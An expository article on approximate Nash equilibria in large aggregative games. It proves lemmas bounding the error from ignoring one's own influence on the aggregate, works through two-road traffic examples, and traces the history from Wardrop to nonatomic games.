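# Approximate Nash equilibria from approximate best responses in large aggregative games

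## Games in which payoffs depend on a total or an average

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on a summary of everyone's actions, called the aggregate. The aggregate may be a total, an average, a market price, or a short list of such numbers. Voting, selling wheat and driving to work roughly fit this form, because each person's payoff depends on how many others take each action and hardly ever on who they are. Reinhard Selten proposed this class of games in a 1970 monograph on the pricing policy of firms with several products.

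Aggregative games appeal to theorists because a player who wants to choose well needs little more than a forecast of the aggregate, whereas in an ordinary game the player has to forecast what each of the others will do. The forecast is not quite enough because the player's own action is part of the aggregate, so switching actions changes it. In a large population this change is usually tiny, and a player may ignore it, as a small farmer ignores the effect of one harvest on the price of wheat. The theory of approximate equilibrium in large aggregative games measures the error that comes from ignoring it.

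### Best responses and equilibrium

In a game with $n$ players, each player $i$ chooses an action $x_i$, usually from $m$ possible actions, though some models allow a continuous range, such as the quantities a firm could produce. A profile $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ lists every player's action. Writing the profile as $(x_i, x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ lists the actions of everyone except $i$, makes it easier to describe a change in player $i$'s action alone. The payoff $u_i(x)$ measures how well player $i$ does under $x$. Higher payoffs are better, so a driver's payoff is minus the travel time.

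An action is a best response if no other action would have paid the player more, given what the others did:

$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \ge u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) \quad \text{for every alternative } x_i'.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response (Nash, 1950, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*). Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe it as a set of choices that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment.

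Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. A pure strategy is a single definite action. A player using a mixed strategy picks an action at random, with probabilities the player sets, and compares strategies by their expected payoffs. If only pure strategies are allowed, an equilibrium may not exist. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, at least one player could always do better by switching actions.

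Exact equilibrium is a demanding standard, and most results about large games settle for an approximate one. Call the most that a player could add to their payoff by switching, while the others stay put, the player's gain from deviation:

$$\max_{x_i'} \; u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

A player's action is an $\eta$-best response if the player can gain at most $\eta$ by switching to another action while the others keep theirs. An action profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if every player's action is an $\varepsilon$-best response. When $\varepsilon = 0$, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

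Some papers define approximate Nash equilibrium more loosely. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2024) allows up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the players to gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. With a million players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, up to 10,000 of them could each gain more than 0.01, while the definition above allows none to do so.

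$\varepsilon$ is measured in units of payoff, so a gain of 0.01 means little without knowing the scale, which authors commonly fix by restricting payoffs to an interval such as $[0,1]$ or $[-1,1]$. A small $\varepsilon$ limits regret but does not guarantee that play is close to an exact equilibrium. In *Obvious approximate symmetric equilibrium in games with many players*, an earlier version of their paper, Chen, Wu and Xu give a sequence of increasingly large games in which approximate equilibria, with $\varepsilon$ shrinking to zero, converge to a pattern of play that no sequence of exact equilibria approaches.

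### The aggregate

Write $S(x)$ for the aggregate that the profile $x$ produces. A game is aggregative if each payoff has the form

$$u_i(x) = u_i(x_i, S(x)),$$

and *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) still uses this definition, in other letters. For instance:

- In a two-party vote, $x_i$ is 1 or 0 and $S(x)$ is the share of voters who chose 1.
- In a market, $x_i$ is a firm's output, $S(x)$ is the price that total output brings about, and profit is $x_i S(x)$ minus the firm's costs.
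- On a road network, $x_i$ is a route, $S(x)$ lists the share of drivers on each road, and the payoff is minus the travel time.

The road network needs an aggregate with several components, and $d$ denotes their number. According to *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025), research began with the case where each player's choice and the aggregate are both single numbers. Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, use $d$ components, each a sum of separate contributions from the players. This form covers every anonymous game, meaning one in which payoffs depend on how many others choose each action and not on who they are. The aggregate then has one component per action, so $d = m$, and each component counts the players who chose that action.

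A game whose payoffs depend on a total or an average takes far fewer numbers to describe than a general game. With a hundred voters and two actions, a full table of one voter's payoffs has $2^{100}$ entries, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If the payoffs depend only on the voter's own choice and the vote share, the table needs just two hundred entries, one for each of the hundred possible shares under each of the two choices.

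The definition alone, however, excludes no games. Kearns and Mansour (2013) point out in *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence*, first presented in 2002, that any game fits the formula if the aggregate can carry enough information. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and the aggregate is the sum of these choices with weight 1/2 for player 1, 1/4 for player 2, 1/8 for player 3 and so on. The total encodes the entire profile, so payoffs can be any function of the profile. But player 1 alone can change the total by 1/2, and unrelated profiles can have totals only $2^{-n}$ apart, so payoffs may have to change sharply when the total barely changes. Useful results need two further assumptions, one to rule out each of these problems.

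### Small influence and smooth payoffs

The influence bound, $\gamma$, is the most that any one player can change the aggregate by switching action:

$$\| S(x_i, x_{-i}) - S(x_i', x_{-i}) \| \le \gamma \quad \text{for all } i,\, x_i,\, x_i' \text{ and } x_{-i}.$$

The double bars stand for the largest change in any single component; when $d = 1$ they are an absolute value. If the aggregate is a vote share, then $\gamma = 1/n$; with 100 voters, for example, one vote moves the share by one percentage point. Cummings and colleagues assume that $\gamma$ shrinks as the population grows, but no faster than $1/n$. If it shrank faster, even the whole population acting together could barely move the aggregate, so each player's payoff would hardly depend on what the others did.

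The Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the most that a payoff changes per unit change in the aggregate while the player's own action stays the same:

$$| u_i(x_i, s) - u_i(x_i, s') | \le L \, \| s - s' \|.$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are any two possible values of the aggregate. Neither constant means much alone, because both depend on the units. Measuring traffic by the number of cars instead of the share of cars multiplies $\gamma$ by $n$ and divides $L$ by $n$. The product $\gamma L$ stays the same, and it is an upper bound on how much one player's switch can change anyone else's payoff. Cummings and colleagues assume $L = 1$, so their formulas contain $\gamma$ where a more general statement has $\gamma L$.

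The Lipschitz condition limits how much a player's payoff from a fixed action can change with the aggregate. It does not limit the difference in payoff between two actions at the same value of the aggregate. Kearns and Mansour give the example of a staunch Democrat who would find it distasteful to vote Republican, although that single vote would have almost no effect on the election. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a voter gets 0.9 for voting for their own party, plus 0.1 times the party's share of the vote, in an electorate of a million. Switching parties lowers the voter's payoff by 0.9 directly and by one ten-millionth through the share. Each other voter's payoff changes by at most one ten-millionth. So a large population does not make players indifferent to their own actions, and whether they choose well still matters however large $n$ becomes.

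### Responding to the aggregate alone

A player who takes a value $s$ of the aggregate as given, and picks an action that pays best at that value, is playing an aggregative best response to $s$. The approximate version allows a shortfall of $\eta$: the action $x_i$ is an $\eta$-aggregative best response to $s$ if

$$u_i(x_i, s) \ge u_i(x_i', s) - \eta \quad \text{for every alternative } x_i'.$$

Compare this with the condition for an $\eta$-best response, written out for an aggregative game:

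$$u_i(x_i, S(x)) \ge u_i(x_i', S(x_i', x_{-i})) - \eta \quad \text{for every alternative } x_i'.$$

When $s = S(x)$, the left-hand sides agree. On the right, a true best response uses the aggregate after the switch, while an aggregative best response uses the one before it. Other authors call an aggregative best response an "apparent best response" or "best react".

An aggregative best response takes less information to find than a true best response, as well as less effort. Kearns and Mansour give the example of a player who likes consensus and sees what fraction of the population sides with the majority, but not which side the majority is on. This player cannot work out a true best response, because switching sides might raise the fraction or lower it. A player can always find an aggregative best response, because it requires only the observed value and the player's own payoff function.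 Kearns and Mansour's formal model does give each player the value that each of their actions would produce, but they regard the difference as largely a technicality when each player's influence is small.

Players may also respond to a slightly wrong value, such as one from yesterday's traffic report or a published forecast. We write $\alpha$ for a bound on this error, so that $\| s - S(x) \| \le \alpha$. If every player's action is an exact aggregative best response to the actual aggregate $S(x)$, the profile $x$ is a Wardrop equilibrium, named after J. G. Wardrop for his 1952 work on road traffic.

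A Wardrop equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues extend rock, paper and scissors to $n$ players, where each player's payoff is the share of players they beat minus the share they lose to. Suppose 300 people play, with 100 on each action. Every action then has a payoff of zero at those shares, so each player's choice is an exact aggregative best response and the even split is a Wardrop equilibrium. But a player who moves from rock to scissors beats the 100 players on paper and loses to only the 99 left on rock, for a payoff of $\tfrac{1}{300}$. Chen and colleagues prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium for any number of players $n \geq 2$. The even split is still a pure $\tfrac{1}{300}$-Nash equilibrium.

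### A hundred drivers and two roads

Chen and colleagues also supply a routing game small enough to work through by hand. Many drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination and may take either of two roads. Road A is narrow, and its travel time is twice the share of drivers on it. Road B is wide, and its travel time equals the share of drivers on it. Fix the number of drivers at $n = 100$ and let the aggregate $S(x) = s$ be the share on road A. Then

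$$u_i(\text{A}, s) = -2s, \qquad u_i(\text{B}, s) = -(1 - s).$$

When one driver changes roads, $s$ changes by 1/100, so $\gamma = 0.01$. Payoffs change by 2 per unit of $s$ on road A and by 1 on road B, so $L = 2$ and $\gamma L = 0.02$.

Suppose 40 drivers are on A and 60 on B, so the trip takes 0.80 on A and 0.60 on B. A driver on A who treats these times as fixed expects to save 0.20 by switching. The actual saving is 0.19, because the driver's own car raises the time on B to 0.61. Each of the 39 drivers left on A saves 0.02, which is exactly $\gamma L$, and each of the 60 already on B loses 0.01, so the switch affects the driver who makes it about ten times as much as anyone else.

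The two roads take equally long when $2s = 1 - s$, which means a third of the drivers use A. Drivers could aim for that split without coordinating if each chose A with probability 1/3. Chen and colleagues work out how good this mixed strategy is when everybody uses it. With a hundred drivers, the expected time is 0.68 for a driver who takes A and 0.67 for one who takes B, since each driver adds to the traffic on the road they pick. A driver who randomises therefore takes 0.6733 on average and could save 1/300 by always taking B. With $n$ drivers, the saving is $1/(3n)$.

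That is an average over many mornings. On a particular morning, the number of drivers on A has a standard deviation of nearly five, so a split of 38 to 62 would not be unusual, and a driver on A that day could have saved 0.13 by taking the other road. The fluctuations in the shares shrink as the number of drivers grows, but they are still substantial with a hundred drivers. Chen and colleagues show that, for a broad class of games, the probability that the realised choices also form an approximate equilibrium tends to one as the number of players grows.

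Suppose each driver in the example must choose one road with certainty. Travel times are equal only when a third of the drivers take A, and 100 is not divisible by three. One road is therefore always slower, and some driver on it would prefer the other road if traffic stayed as it was, so the game has no Wardrop equilibrium in pure strategies. Nash's theorem does not guarantee one, because it covers only equilibria in mixed strategies that are based on true best responses.

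Suppose each player in a large aggregative game chooses a strategy whose payoff is within some $\eta$ of the best possible, holding the aggregate fixed. How much could a player still gain by deviating once their own effect on the aggregate is counted? And does a profile exist in which all players respond this well to the aggregate that their strategies produce?

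## From responding to the aggregate to approximate equilibrium

A player who treats the aggregate as fixed misjudges the payoff from switching actions by at most $L\gamma$, the most that the switch can change the payoff by moving the aggregate. Cummings and colleagues develop this observation in three short lemmas, which they need for a mediator that recommends actions to players with private preferences. The versions below restore a general $L$ and, like the originals, concern pure strategies.

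### Ignoring one's own effect

Fix a profile $x$ and a player $i$, and let $a$ be any other action open to that player. Write $s = S(x)$ for the aggregate as it stands and $s^a = S(a, x_{-i})$ for the aggregate after a switch to $a$. One player can change the aggregate by at most $\gamma$, so $\|s - s^a\| \le \gamma$, and the Lipschitz condition then gives

$$|u_i(a, s) - u_i(a, s^a)| \le L\gamma.$$

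The left side contains two estimates of the payoff from $a$, one that ignores the player's own effect on the aggregate and one that includes it. The first two lemmas use this inequality in opposite directions.

*Lemma 1.* If $x_i$ is an $\eta$-best response, then $x_i$ is also an $(\eta + L\gamma)$-aggregative best response to $S(x)$.

*Proof.* For every alternative $a$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i(x_i, s) &\ge u_i(a, s^a) - \eta && \text{because } x_i \text{ is an } \eta\text{-best response,}\\
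&\ge u_i(a, s) - L\gamma - \eta && \text{by the inequality above.}
\end{aligned}
$$

*Lemma 2.* If every player's action is an $\eta$-aggregative best response to $S(x)$, then $x$ is an $(\eta + L\gamma)$-Nash equilibrium.

*Proof.* For every player $i$ and every alternative $a$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i(x_i, s) &\ge u_i(a, s) - \eta && \text{because } x_i \text{ is an } \eta\text{-aggregative best response,}\\
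&\ge u_i(a, s^a) - L\gamma - \eta && \text{by the inequality above.}
\end{aligned}
$$

So no player can gain more than $\eta + L\gamma$ by switching alone.

Kearns and Mansour gave a version of Lemma 2 in 2002 that uses a bound on the derivative of the payoffs in place of $L$. Setting $\eta = 0$ in Lemma 2 shows that every Wardrop equilibrium is an $L\gamma$-Nash equilibrium. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) gives this result for continuous choices, where a player who switches between actions of size at most $R$ changes an average over $n$ players by at most $2R/n$.

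*Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (Bläsius, Laupichler et al., 2025) calls a traveller's response "impact-aware" if it accounts for the traveller's own effect on the cost of a road, and "impact-blind" if it does not. The difference can matter a good deal when there are few players. In *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann et al., 2023), red and blue agents choose among shared resources, such as schools or pubs, and each wants company of its own colour. Let an agent's payoff be the fraction of users of its chosen resource who share its colour. (The general model caps this payoff at a threshold.) Suppose there are two pubs, each with one red and one blue agent. Every agent gets 1/2 and the other pub also appears to offer 1/2, so nobody has an apparent reason to move. But a red agent who moved would be one of two reds among three agents, for a payoff of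 2/3. The profile is a Wardrop equilibrium in which every player could gain 1/6 by moving.

With 50 of each colour in each pub, the gain falls to 1/202. Yet $\gamma$ is a bound over all profiles, and it does not shrink as this game grows. However many agents there are, some profile leaves a pub with just one red and one blue agent, and either of them can change the fraction by 1/2 by leaving. Lemma 2 is still useful here because its proof needs the influence bound only at the profile in question. When both pubs hold 100 people, one departure or arrival changes a fraction by at most 1/198, and this smaller number can replace $\gamma$. Gadea Harder and colleagues also prove, without assuming many agents, that there are impact-blind equilibria in which no agent could double its payoff by moving.

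Economists use the term "aggregate-taking" by analogy with price-taking. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2002), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small*, define an optimal aggregate-taking strategy as one that is best given the aggregate that results when all players adopt it. They study players who are not negligible but act as if they were. Consider two firms with a unit cost of 20, selling at a price of 100 minus total output. If each makes 40 units, the price is 20 and profits are zero, and a firm that takes this price as given cannot do better with any other output. But a firm that cut its output to 20 would raise the price to 40 and earn 400, while its rival would earn 800, so the original outputs are far from a Nash equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that in a broad class of symmetric games, where a higher aggregate weakens the incentive to raise one's own action, a lone deviator from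 aggregate-taking never earns more than the others. Firms that imitate whoever earns most may therefore settle on aggregate-taking even in a small market. This result compares players' payoffs with each other, whereas the lemmas bound absolute payoffs.

### Responding to a forecast

Lemma 2 assumes that players respond to the actual aggregate. Usually they have only an estimate of it.

*Lemma 3.* If $x_i$ is an $\eta$-aggregative best response to $s$ and $\|s - s'\| \le \alpha$, then $x_i$ is an $(\eta + 2L\alpha)$-aggregative best response to $s'$.

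*Proof.* For every alternative $a$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i(x_i, s') &\ge u_i(x_i, s) - L\alpha && \text{by the Lipschitz condition for } x_i,\\
&\ge u_i(a, s) - \eta - L\alpha && \text{because } x_i \text{ is an } \eta\text{-aggregative best response to } s,\\
&\ge u_i(a, s') - \eta - 2L\alpha && \text{by the Lipschitz condition for } a.
\end{aligned}
$$

Now suppose that each player plays an $\eta$-aggregative best response to a forecast within $\alpha$ of the true aggregate $S(x)$. By Lemma 3, each action is an $(\eta + 2L\alpha)$-aggregative best response to $S(x)$ itself. By Lemma 2, the profile is then an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with

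$$\varepsilon = \eta + 2L\alpha + L\gamma.$$

Lemma 3 applies to each player separately, so the players can use different forecasts. One may rely on yesterday's figures and another on a guess, provided both forecasts are within $\alpha$ of the true value.

Forecast error enters this formula twice because a player choosing between two actions compares their payoffs, and a wrong forecast can distort both. In the worst case, it makes the chosen action look better than it is and the alternative look worse, so the two errors add up. Own influence enters only once because the actual aggregate already includes the player's current action, so ignoring that influence distorts only the payoff from switching.

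### Games in which the bounds are exact

None of these bounds can be improved without further assumptions. In a game of conformists, for example, each of $n$ players chooses action 1 or action 0, and $s$ is the share who choose 1. The payoff is $s - \tfrac12$ from action 1 and $\tfrac12 - s$ from action 0, so players want to be in the majority. Here $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/n$.

With 100 players split evenly, both actions have a payoff of zero and everyone is playing an exact aggregative best response. A player who switches makes the split 51 to 49 and gets a payoff of 0.01, which is exactly $L\gamma$, as in Lemma 2.

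To see the effect of a bad forecast, suppose all 100 players expect an even split. Either action is then a best response to the forecast, so suppose 60 choose action 1 and 40 choose action 0. The forecast is off by $\alpha = 0.1$. Each of the 40 receives $-0.1$, while the players who chose action 1 receive 0.1, a shortfall of 0.2, or $2L\alpha$. If one of the 40 switched, the share on action 1 would rise to 0.61 and the switcher would receive 0.11. The true gain is 0.21, which equals $2L\alpha + L\gamma$, so the combined bound is exact too.

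The example for Lemma 1 needs players who prefer to be in the minority, so we exchange the two payoffs and let 101 players split 51 to 50. A player on the crowded side receives $-\tfrac{1}{202}$ and sees $+\tfrac{1}{202}$ on the other side, an apparent gain of $\tfrac{1}{101}$. But if the player switches, the other side becomes the crowded one, so the true gain is zero. The player's current action is therefore an exact best response, but it falls short of being an aggregative best response by exactly $L\gamma$.

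Adding $\eta$ to every player's payoff from the action that the player in question did not choose gives examples with $\eta > 0$, because it raises both the true and the apparent gain by $\eta$. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant gives examples for other values of $L$.

### Two roads, one driver at a time

A player's own influence on the aggregate acts in opposite directions for the conformists and their opposites, but in road traffic it always acts in the same direction. In the earlier example with a hundred drivers, the travel time on road A is twice the share of drivers on it, the travel time on road B equals the share on it, and $L\gamma = 0.02$.

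Suppose 34 drivers take A and 66 take B. The trip takes 0.68 on A and 0.66 on B, so a driver on A who ignores their own effect on traffic expects to gain 0.02 by switching. With 67 cars on B, the trip there would take 0.67, so the true gain is 0.01. Lemma 2 with $\eta = 0.02$ guarantees only that no driver can gain more than 0.04.

Now suppose 33 drivers take A and 67 take B. The times are 0.66 and 0.67, so a driver on B who compares them expects to save 0.01 by switching. But a 34th car would raise the time on A to 0.68, so the driver's trip would take 0.01 longer. A driver who moved from A to B would go from 0.66 to 0.68. No driver can gain by switching, so the profile is an exact Nash equilibrium, even though the current times make A look better to all 67 drivers on B.

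| Drivers on A and B | Possible switch | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 and 66 | A to B | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 33 and 67 | B to A | 0.01 | −0.01 |

In both cases the apparent gain is too high, because a driver who joins a road slows it down. Bläsius and colleagues contrast this with shared transport, where costs fall as more people use a route, so a traveller who switches gains more than it appeared. The general lemmas can be sharpened when the direction of this effect is known. If extra users can only make an option worse, an agent never gains more from a switch than it appears to, so every $\eta$-aggregative best response is an $\eta$-best response and the term $L\gamma$ in Lemma 2 disappears. If extra users can only make an option better, the term disappears from Lemma 1 instead. The agents who want company of their own colour are an example of the second case. Gadea Harder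 and colleagues note that for these agents every impact-aware equilibrium is also impact-blind, but the converse does not hold.

The forecast bound is also loose on these roads. Suppose a radio station announces that a third of drivers will take A. Both roads look equally fast, so any choice is an exact best response to the announcement, and 40 drivers happen to take A. The forecast is off by 1/15, and the combined bound is about 0.29. The true gain for a driver on A at this split is 0.19, as before. The bound is loose partly because $L = 2$ is the slope of the narrow road, whereas times on the wide road change only half as fast. The rest of the gap comes from the driver's own effect on travel times, which here reduces the gain from switching.

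Impact-blind drivers never settle down in this game, even if they move one at a time. With 33 drivers on A and 67 on B, a driver on B sees a gain and moves to A. With 34 on A and 66 on B, a driver on A sees a gain and moves to B, and the cycle repeats. Bläsius and colleagues point out that congested networks in general allow such cycles. This one is harmless because the profile is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium at every step.

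### Everyone at once

Suppose all hundred drivers see this morning's 34 and 66 split and choose a road for tomorrow. B is faster, so it is an exact aggregative best response for each of them, and tomorrow all hundred take it. Their trip then takes 1.00. A driver who switched to the empty road A would take 0.02, a gain of 0.98.

Each driver is still only one car in a hundred, so none of them made a large error about their own influence. But a hundred drivers responding together can move the aggregate a long way, and here their responses made the forecast wrong. In the lemmas' terms, the forecast was 0.34 and the true share on A was 0, so $\alpha = 0.34$ and the combined bound is $2 \times 2 \times 0.34 + 0.02 = 1.38$. The bound holds but is uninformative, because no driver can save more than the 1.00 that the trip takes. If the drivers respond again the next day, all of them take A, and the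 trip then takes 2.00.

Traffic modellers ran into this problem early. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a planner that sent every trip it re-routed to whichever of two similar routes had been faster, so the other route could be faster in the next run. As a crude remedy, when the swings became strongly visible, the modellers discarded the latest set of plans and re-routed a smaller percentage of trips.

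The same thing happens in an experiment with decision-makers who reason about each other. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents, all running on one GPT model, chose daily between two identical roads. The trip took $20 + 80k/50$ minutes on a road with $k$ agents, so one agent's switch changed a travel time by only 1.6 minutes. The agents knew the rules and their own recent travel times. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other, and an agent on the slower road could have saved 11.2 minutes by moving alone. All 29 moved and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the split became 2 to 48. An agent on the crowded road could then have saved 72 minutes by moving alone. Across the ten runs of this version, nearly every agent changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes, against 60 with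 an even split.

In another version the agents received a daily message that named the road with less traffic the day before and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it. The swings stopped, but the result was hardly better. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road, apparently because they expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 by switching alone. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. The agents mispredicted what the other 49 would do, and no bound on individual influence limits that error. Groups of 20 people who received the same message stayed close to an even split, so the failure is not inevitable. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that similar agents are especially at risk because they tend to interpret a shared message the same way.

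### Finding a consistent profile

Lemma 2 therefore has to start from a profile in which the players respond well to the aggregate value that their own responses produce. It converts such a profile into an approximate equilibrium but does not show that such a profile exists.

The two-road example shows why this is a separate problem. Let $V(s)$ be the share of drivers on A when all of them respond exactly to a forecast $s$. If $s$ is below a third, A looks faster and $V(s) = 1$. If $s$ is above a third, B looks faster and $V(s) = 0$. So every forecast other than exactly one third is wrong by more than a third. At one third the drivers are indifferent, and the forecast's accuracy depends on how they break the tie. It is nearly right if the tie-breaking rule sends 33 of them to A and 67 to B, but badly wrong if the rule sends all of them to A. With a single aggregate, Kearns and Mansour handle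 such a jump in $V$ by having some players respond to a value just below the jump and the rest to a value just above it.

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but when players randomise, there is no single aggregate for them to respond to. Cummings and colleagues warn that a best response to the expected aggregate need not be a best response to the spread of values around it. Suppose 100 players toss fair coins, $s$ is the share of heads, and a player can take either a safe payment of 0.02 or a payment equal to the distance of $s$ from one half. At the expected share of one half, the distance is zero, so the safe payment is better. But the actual share varies, and its distance from one half averages about 0.04, so the gamble's expected payoff is about twice the safe payment.

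Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2020), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, prove that approximate equilibria in pure strategies exist in a wide class of games whose aggregate is a weighted average of the players' actions. They first let players split themselves between actions. This altered game has an exact equilibrium under mild conditions. On the two roads, each driver would send about 0.33 of the car down A and the rest down B. They then give each player just one of the actions that player was splitting between, choosing the combination whose aggregate is closest to the old one. Each of these actions was a best response to what the others were doing in the split equilibrium. On the two roads, this puts 33 whole drivers on A, which hardly changes the aggregate.

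What makes this work in general is the Shapley–Folkman lemma, a theorem about adding up sets. Each player contributes a set of possible actions, perhaps with large gaps between them, but the set of possible totals has only small gaps relative to its size. For an average with $d$ components, the rounding changes the aggregate by at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the most that one player can change it. If $\gamma$ denotes that most, measured as a straight-line distance, Liu and colleagues obtain a pure $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with

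$$\varepsilon = 2L(\sqrt{d} + 1)\gamma.$$

The $\sqrt{d}$ comes from the rounding and the 1 from the player's own change of action. The factor of 2 appears, as in Lemma 3, because both payoffs in the comparison may contain errors. On the two roads, where one number describes the traffic, the formula gives 0.08. The rounded profile of 33 and 67 does better because it is an exact equilibrium. Liu and colleagues caution that finding the best rounding is hard in general, so a proof that a good profile exists may be of little help in computing it.

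Their theorem also covers payoffs that are less smooth than the Lipschitz condition requires. Suppose a change of size $t$ in the aggregate changes a payoff by at most $Ht^h$, where $H$ is a constant and $0 < h \le 1$. This is Hölder continuity, and $h = 1$ is the Lipschitz case. The proofs of the three lemmas still work with $H\gamma^h$ in place of $L\gamma$ and $H\alpha^h$ in place of $L\alpha$. When $h < 1$, the loss from ignoring one's own influence shrinks more slowly as the number of players grows. If $H = 1$, $\gamma = 1/n$ and $h = \tfrac12$, reducing it to 0.001 takes a million players, compared with a thousand in the Lipschitz case with $L = 1$.

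If payoffs can jump when the aggregate changes slightly, a best response to the aggregate may be far from a best response in the game, even with many players. Suppose a motion needs more than half the votes to pass, and exactly half of a million voters vote for it. A supporter who voted against it by mistake and treats the result as fixed sees no gain from switching, but switching would pass the motion.

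## 1952 to 1985: price-takers, drivers and a continuum of players

Traffic engineers and economists treated each individual's effect on the aggregate as negligible long before anyone bounded the error this causes. Economists call a buyer or seller who ignores their own effect on the price a price-taker. Traffic engineers had no equivalent term, but to predict where traffic would go, they assumed that drivers ignore their own effect on travel times.

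### Two rules for sharing out traffic

Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, asked how traffic would spread over the available routes after a road improvement. Planners usually assumed some speed for each road and sent every vehicle by the quickest route. But speed falls as traffic grows, so sending vehicles down the quickest route may mean that it is no longer the quickest. Wardrop gave each route $i$ a travel time that rises with the extra flow $q_i$ it receives:

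$$t_i = \frac{b_i}{1 - q_i/p_i}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the travel time with no extra traffic, and $p_i$ is the extra flow at which the formula gives an infinite travel time. He then considered two rules for dividing a given total flow among the routes. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be quicker for a single vehicle. The second minimizes the average travel time.

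Suppose two routes take 10 and 15 minutes without extra traffic, their values of $p_i$ are 200 and 300 vehicles an hour, and 175 vehicles an hour must travel. If 100 take the first route and 75 the second, both trips take 20 minutes, so this split satisfies the first rule. A third route that took 25 minutes when empty would stay unused. The second rule puts about 85 vehicles on the first route and 90 on the second, so the trips take about 17.4 and 21.4 minutes and the average falls to 19.5. Wardrop likewise found only a modest advantage for the second rule in a made-up case with three routes.

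He thought the first rule was more likely in practice, because traffic might settle into a state in which no driver could save time by changing routes. Under the second split, a driver on the slower route could still save about four minutes by switching. Kohl in 1841 and Frank Knight in 1924 had described the same tendency, but the first rule is now named after Wardrop.

In the formulas, $q_i$ is an infinitely divisible flow, so a single vehicle adds nothing to it. This distinguishes the rule from a Nash equilibrium, which it resembles when stated in words. In the example, one more vehicle an hour on the second route would raise the time there by about five seconds, which Wardrop's method leaves out. He was more concerned about other omissions, such as the state of the roads and the comfort of driving on them.

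### A continuum of players

Wardrop's flows have no individual players. Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1973) introduced players whose individual influence is exactly zero. They form a continuum, which we can picture as the points between 0 and 1. A group of players has a size, just as an interval has a length, but the game is "nonatomic", meaning that every single player has size zero.

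Let $x(i)$ be player $i$'s action, written as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for each of the others. The aggregate is then an integral,

$$S(x) = \int_0^1 x(i)\, di,$$

and it gives the share of players on each action. Changing one player's action does not change the integral. The influence bound $\gamma$ is therefore zero, a best response to the aggregate is a true best response, and every Wardrop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

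Schmeidler assumed that all players choose from the same finite list of actions, that their payoffs change continuously with what the others do, and that a technical condition holds so that the integrals are meaningful. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies. If each payoff also depends only on the player's own action and the average $S(x)$, an equilibrium exists in pure strategies. Without this restriction on payoffs, some continuum games have only mixed equilibria.

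When payoffs depend on the other players only through the average, we can convert a mixed equilibrium into a pure one. In a mixed equilibrium with aggregate $s$, each player randomises only among actions that are best at $s$. We can instead assign each player one of those actions, dividing the players so that the shares still come to $s$. Because the aggregate is unchanged, every assigned action is still a best response, and the new profile is a pure equilibrium.

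In the earlier example with two roads, a third of the drivers should take the narrow road A, so the drivers at points from 0 to 1/3 can take A and the rest can take B. Unlike a hundred drivers, a continuum can be divided in any proportion. If the players have different tastes, each group of players with the same tastes can be divided in this way. A theorem of Robert Aumann on integrals covers the case where no two players are alike.

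Schmeidler also recovered Nash's theorem for ordinary games from his own. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The large version of the game replaces each player with a crowd that fills half of the interval, and payoffs depend on the average choice in each crowd. In a pure equilibrium of this game, half of each crowd plays heads, which corresponds to the original player's mixed strategy of playing heads with probability one half. Milchtaich, in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, interprets mixed strategies similarly when each player is replaced by finitely many copies. Each copy chooses a single action, and the mixed strategy gives the share of copies that choose each action.

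### Back to finitely many players

No real population is a continuum, so Schmeidler's theorem is useful only if large finite games behave much like games with a continuum of players. Rashid showed that they do in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (1982; journal version 1983). Carmona (2004) states the result in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games*: every sufficiently large game of Schmeidler's kind has an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in which fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the players randomise. In Rashid's games the aggregate is the average of the players' probabilities, so payoffs do not depend on how the random choices turn out.

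Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, credit Rashid with the first result of this type and model one of their proofs on his. The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium and applies the Shapley–Folkman lemma, as Liu and colleagues later did for their rounding. With $m$ actions, the lemma lets all but at most $m - 1$ players switch to a single action that was already a best response, without changing the total, so the number who still have to mix does not grow with the population.

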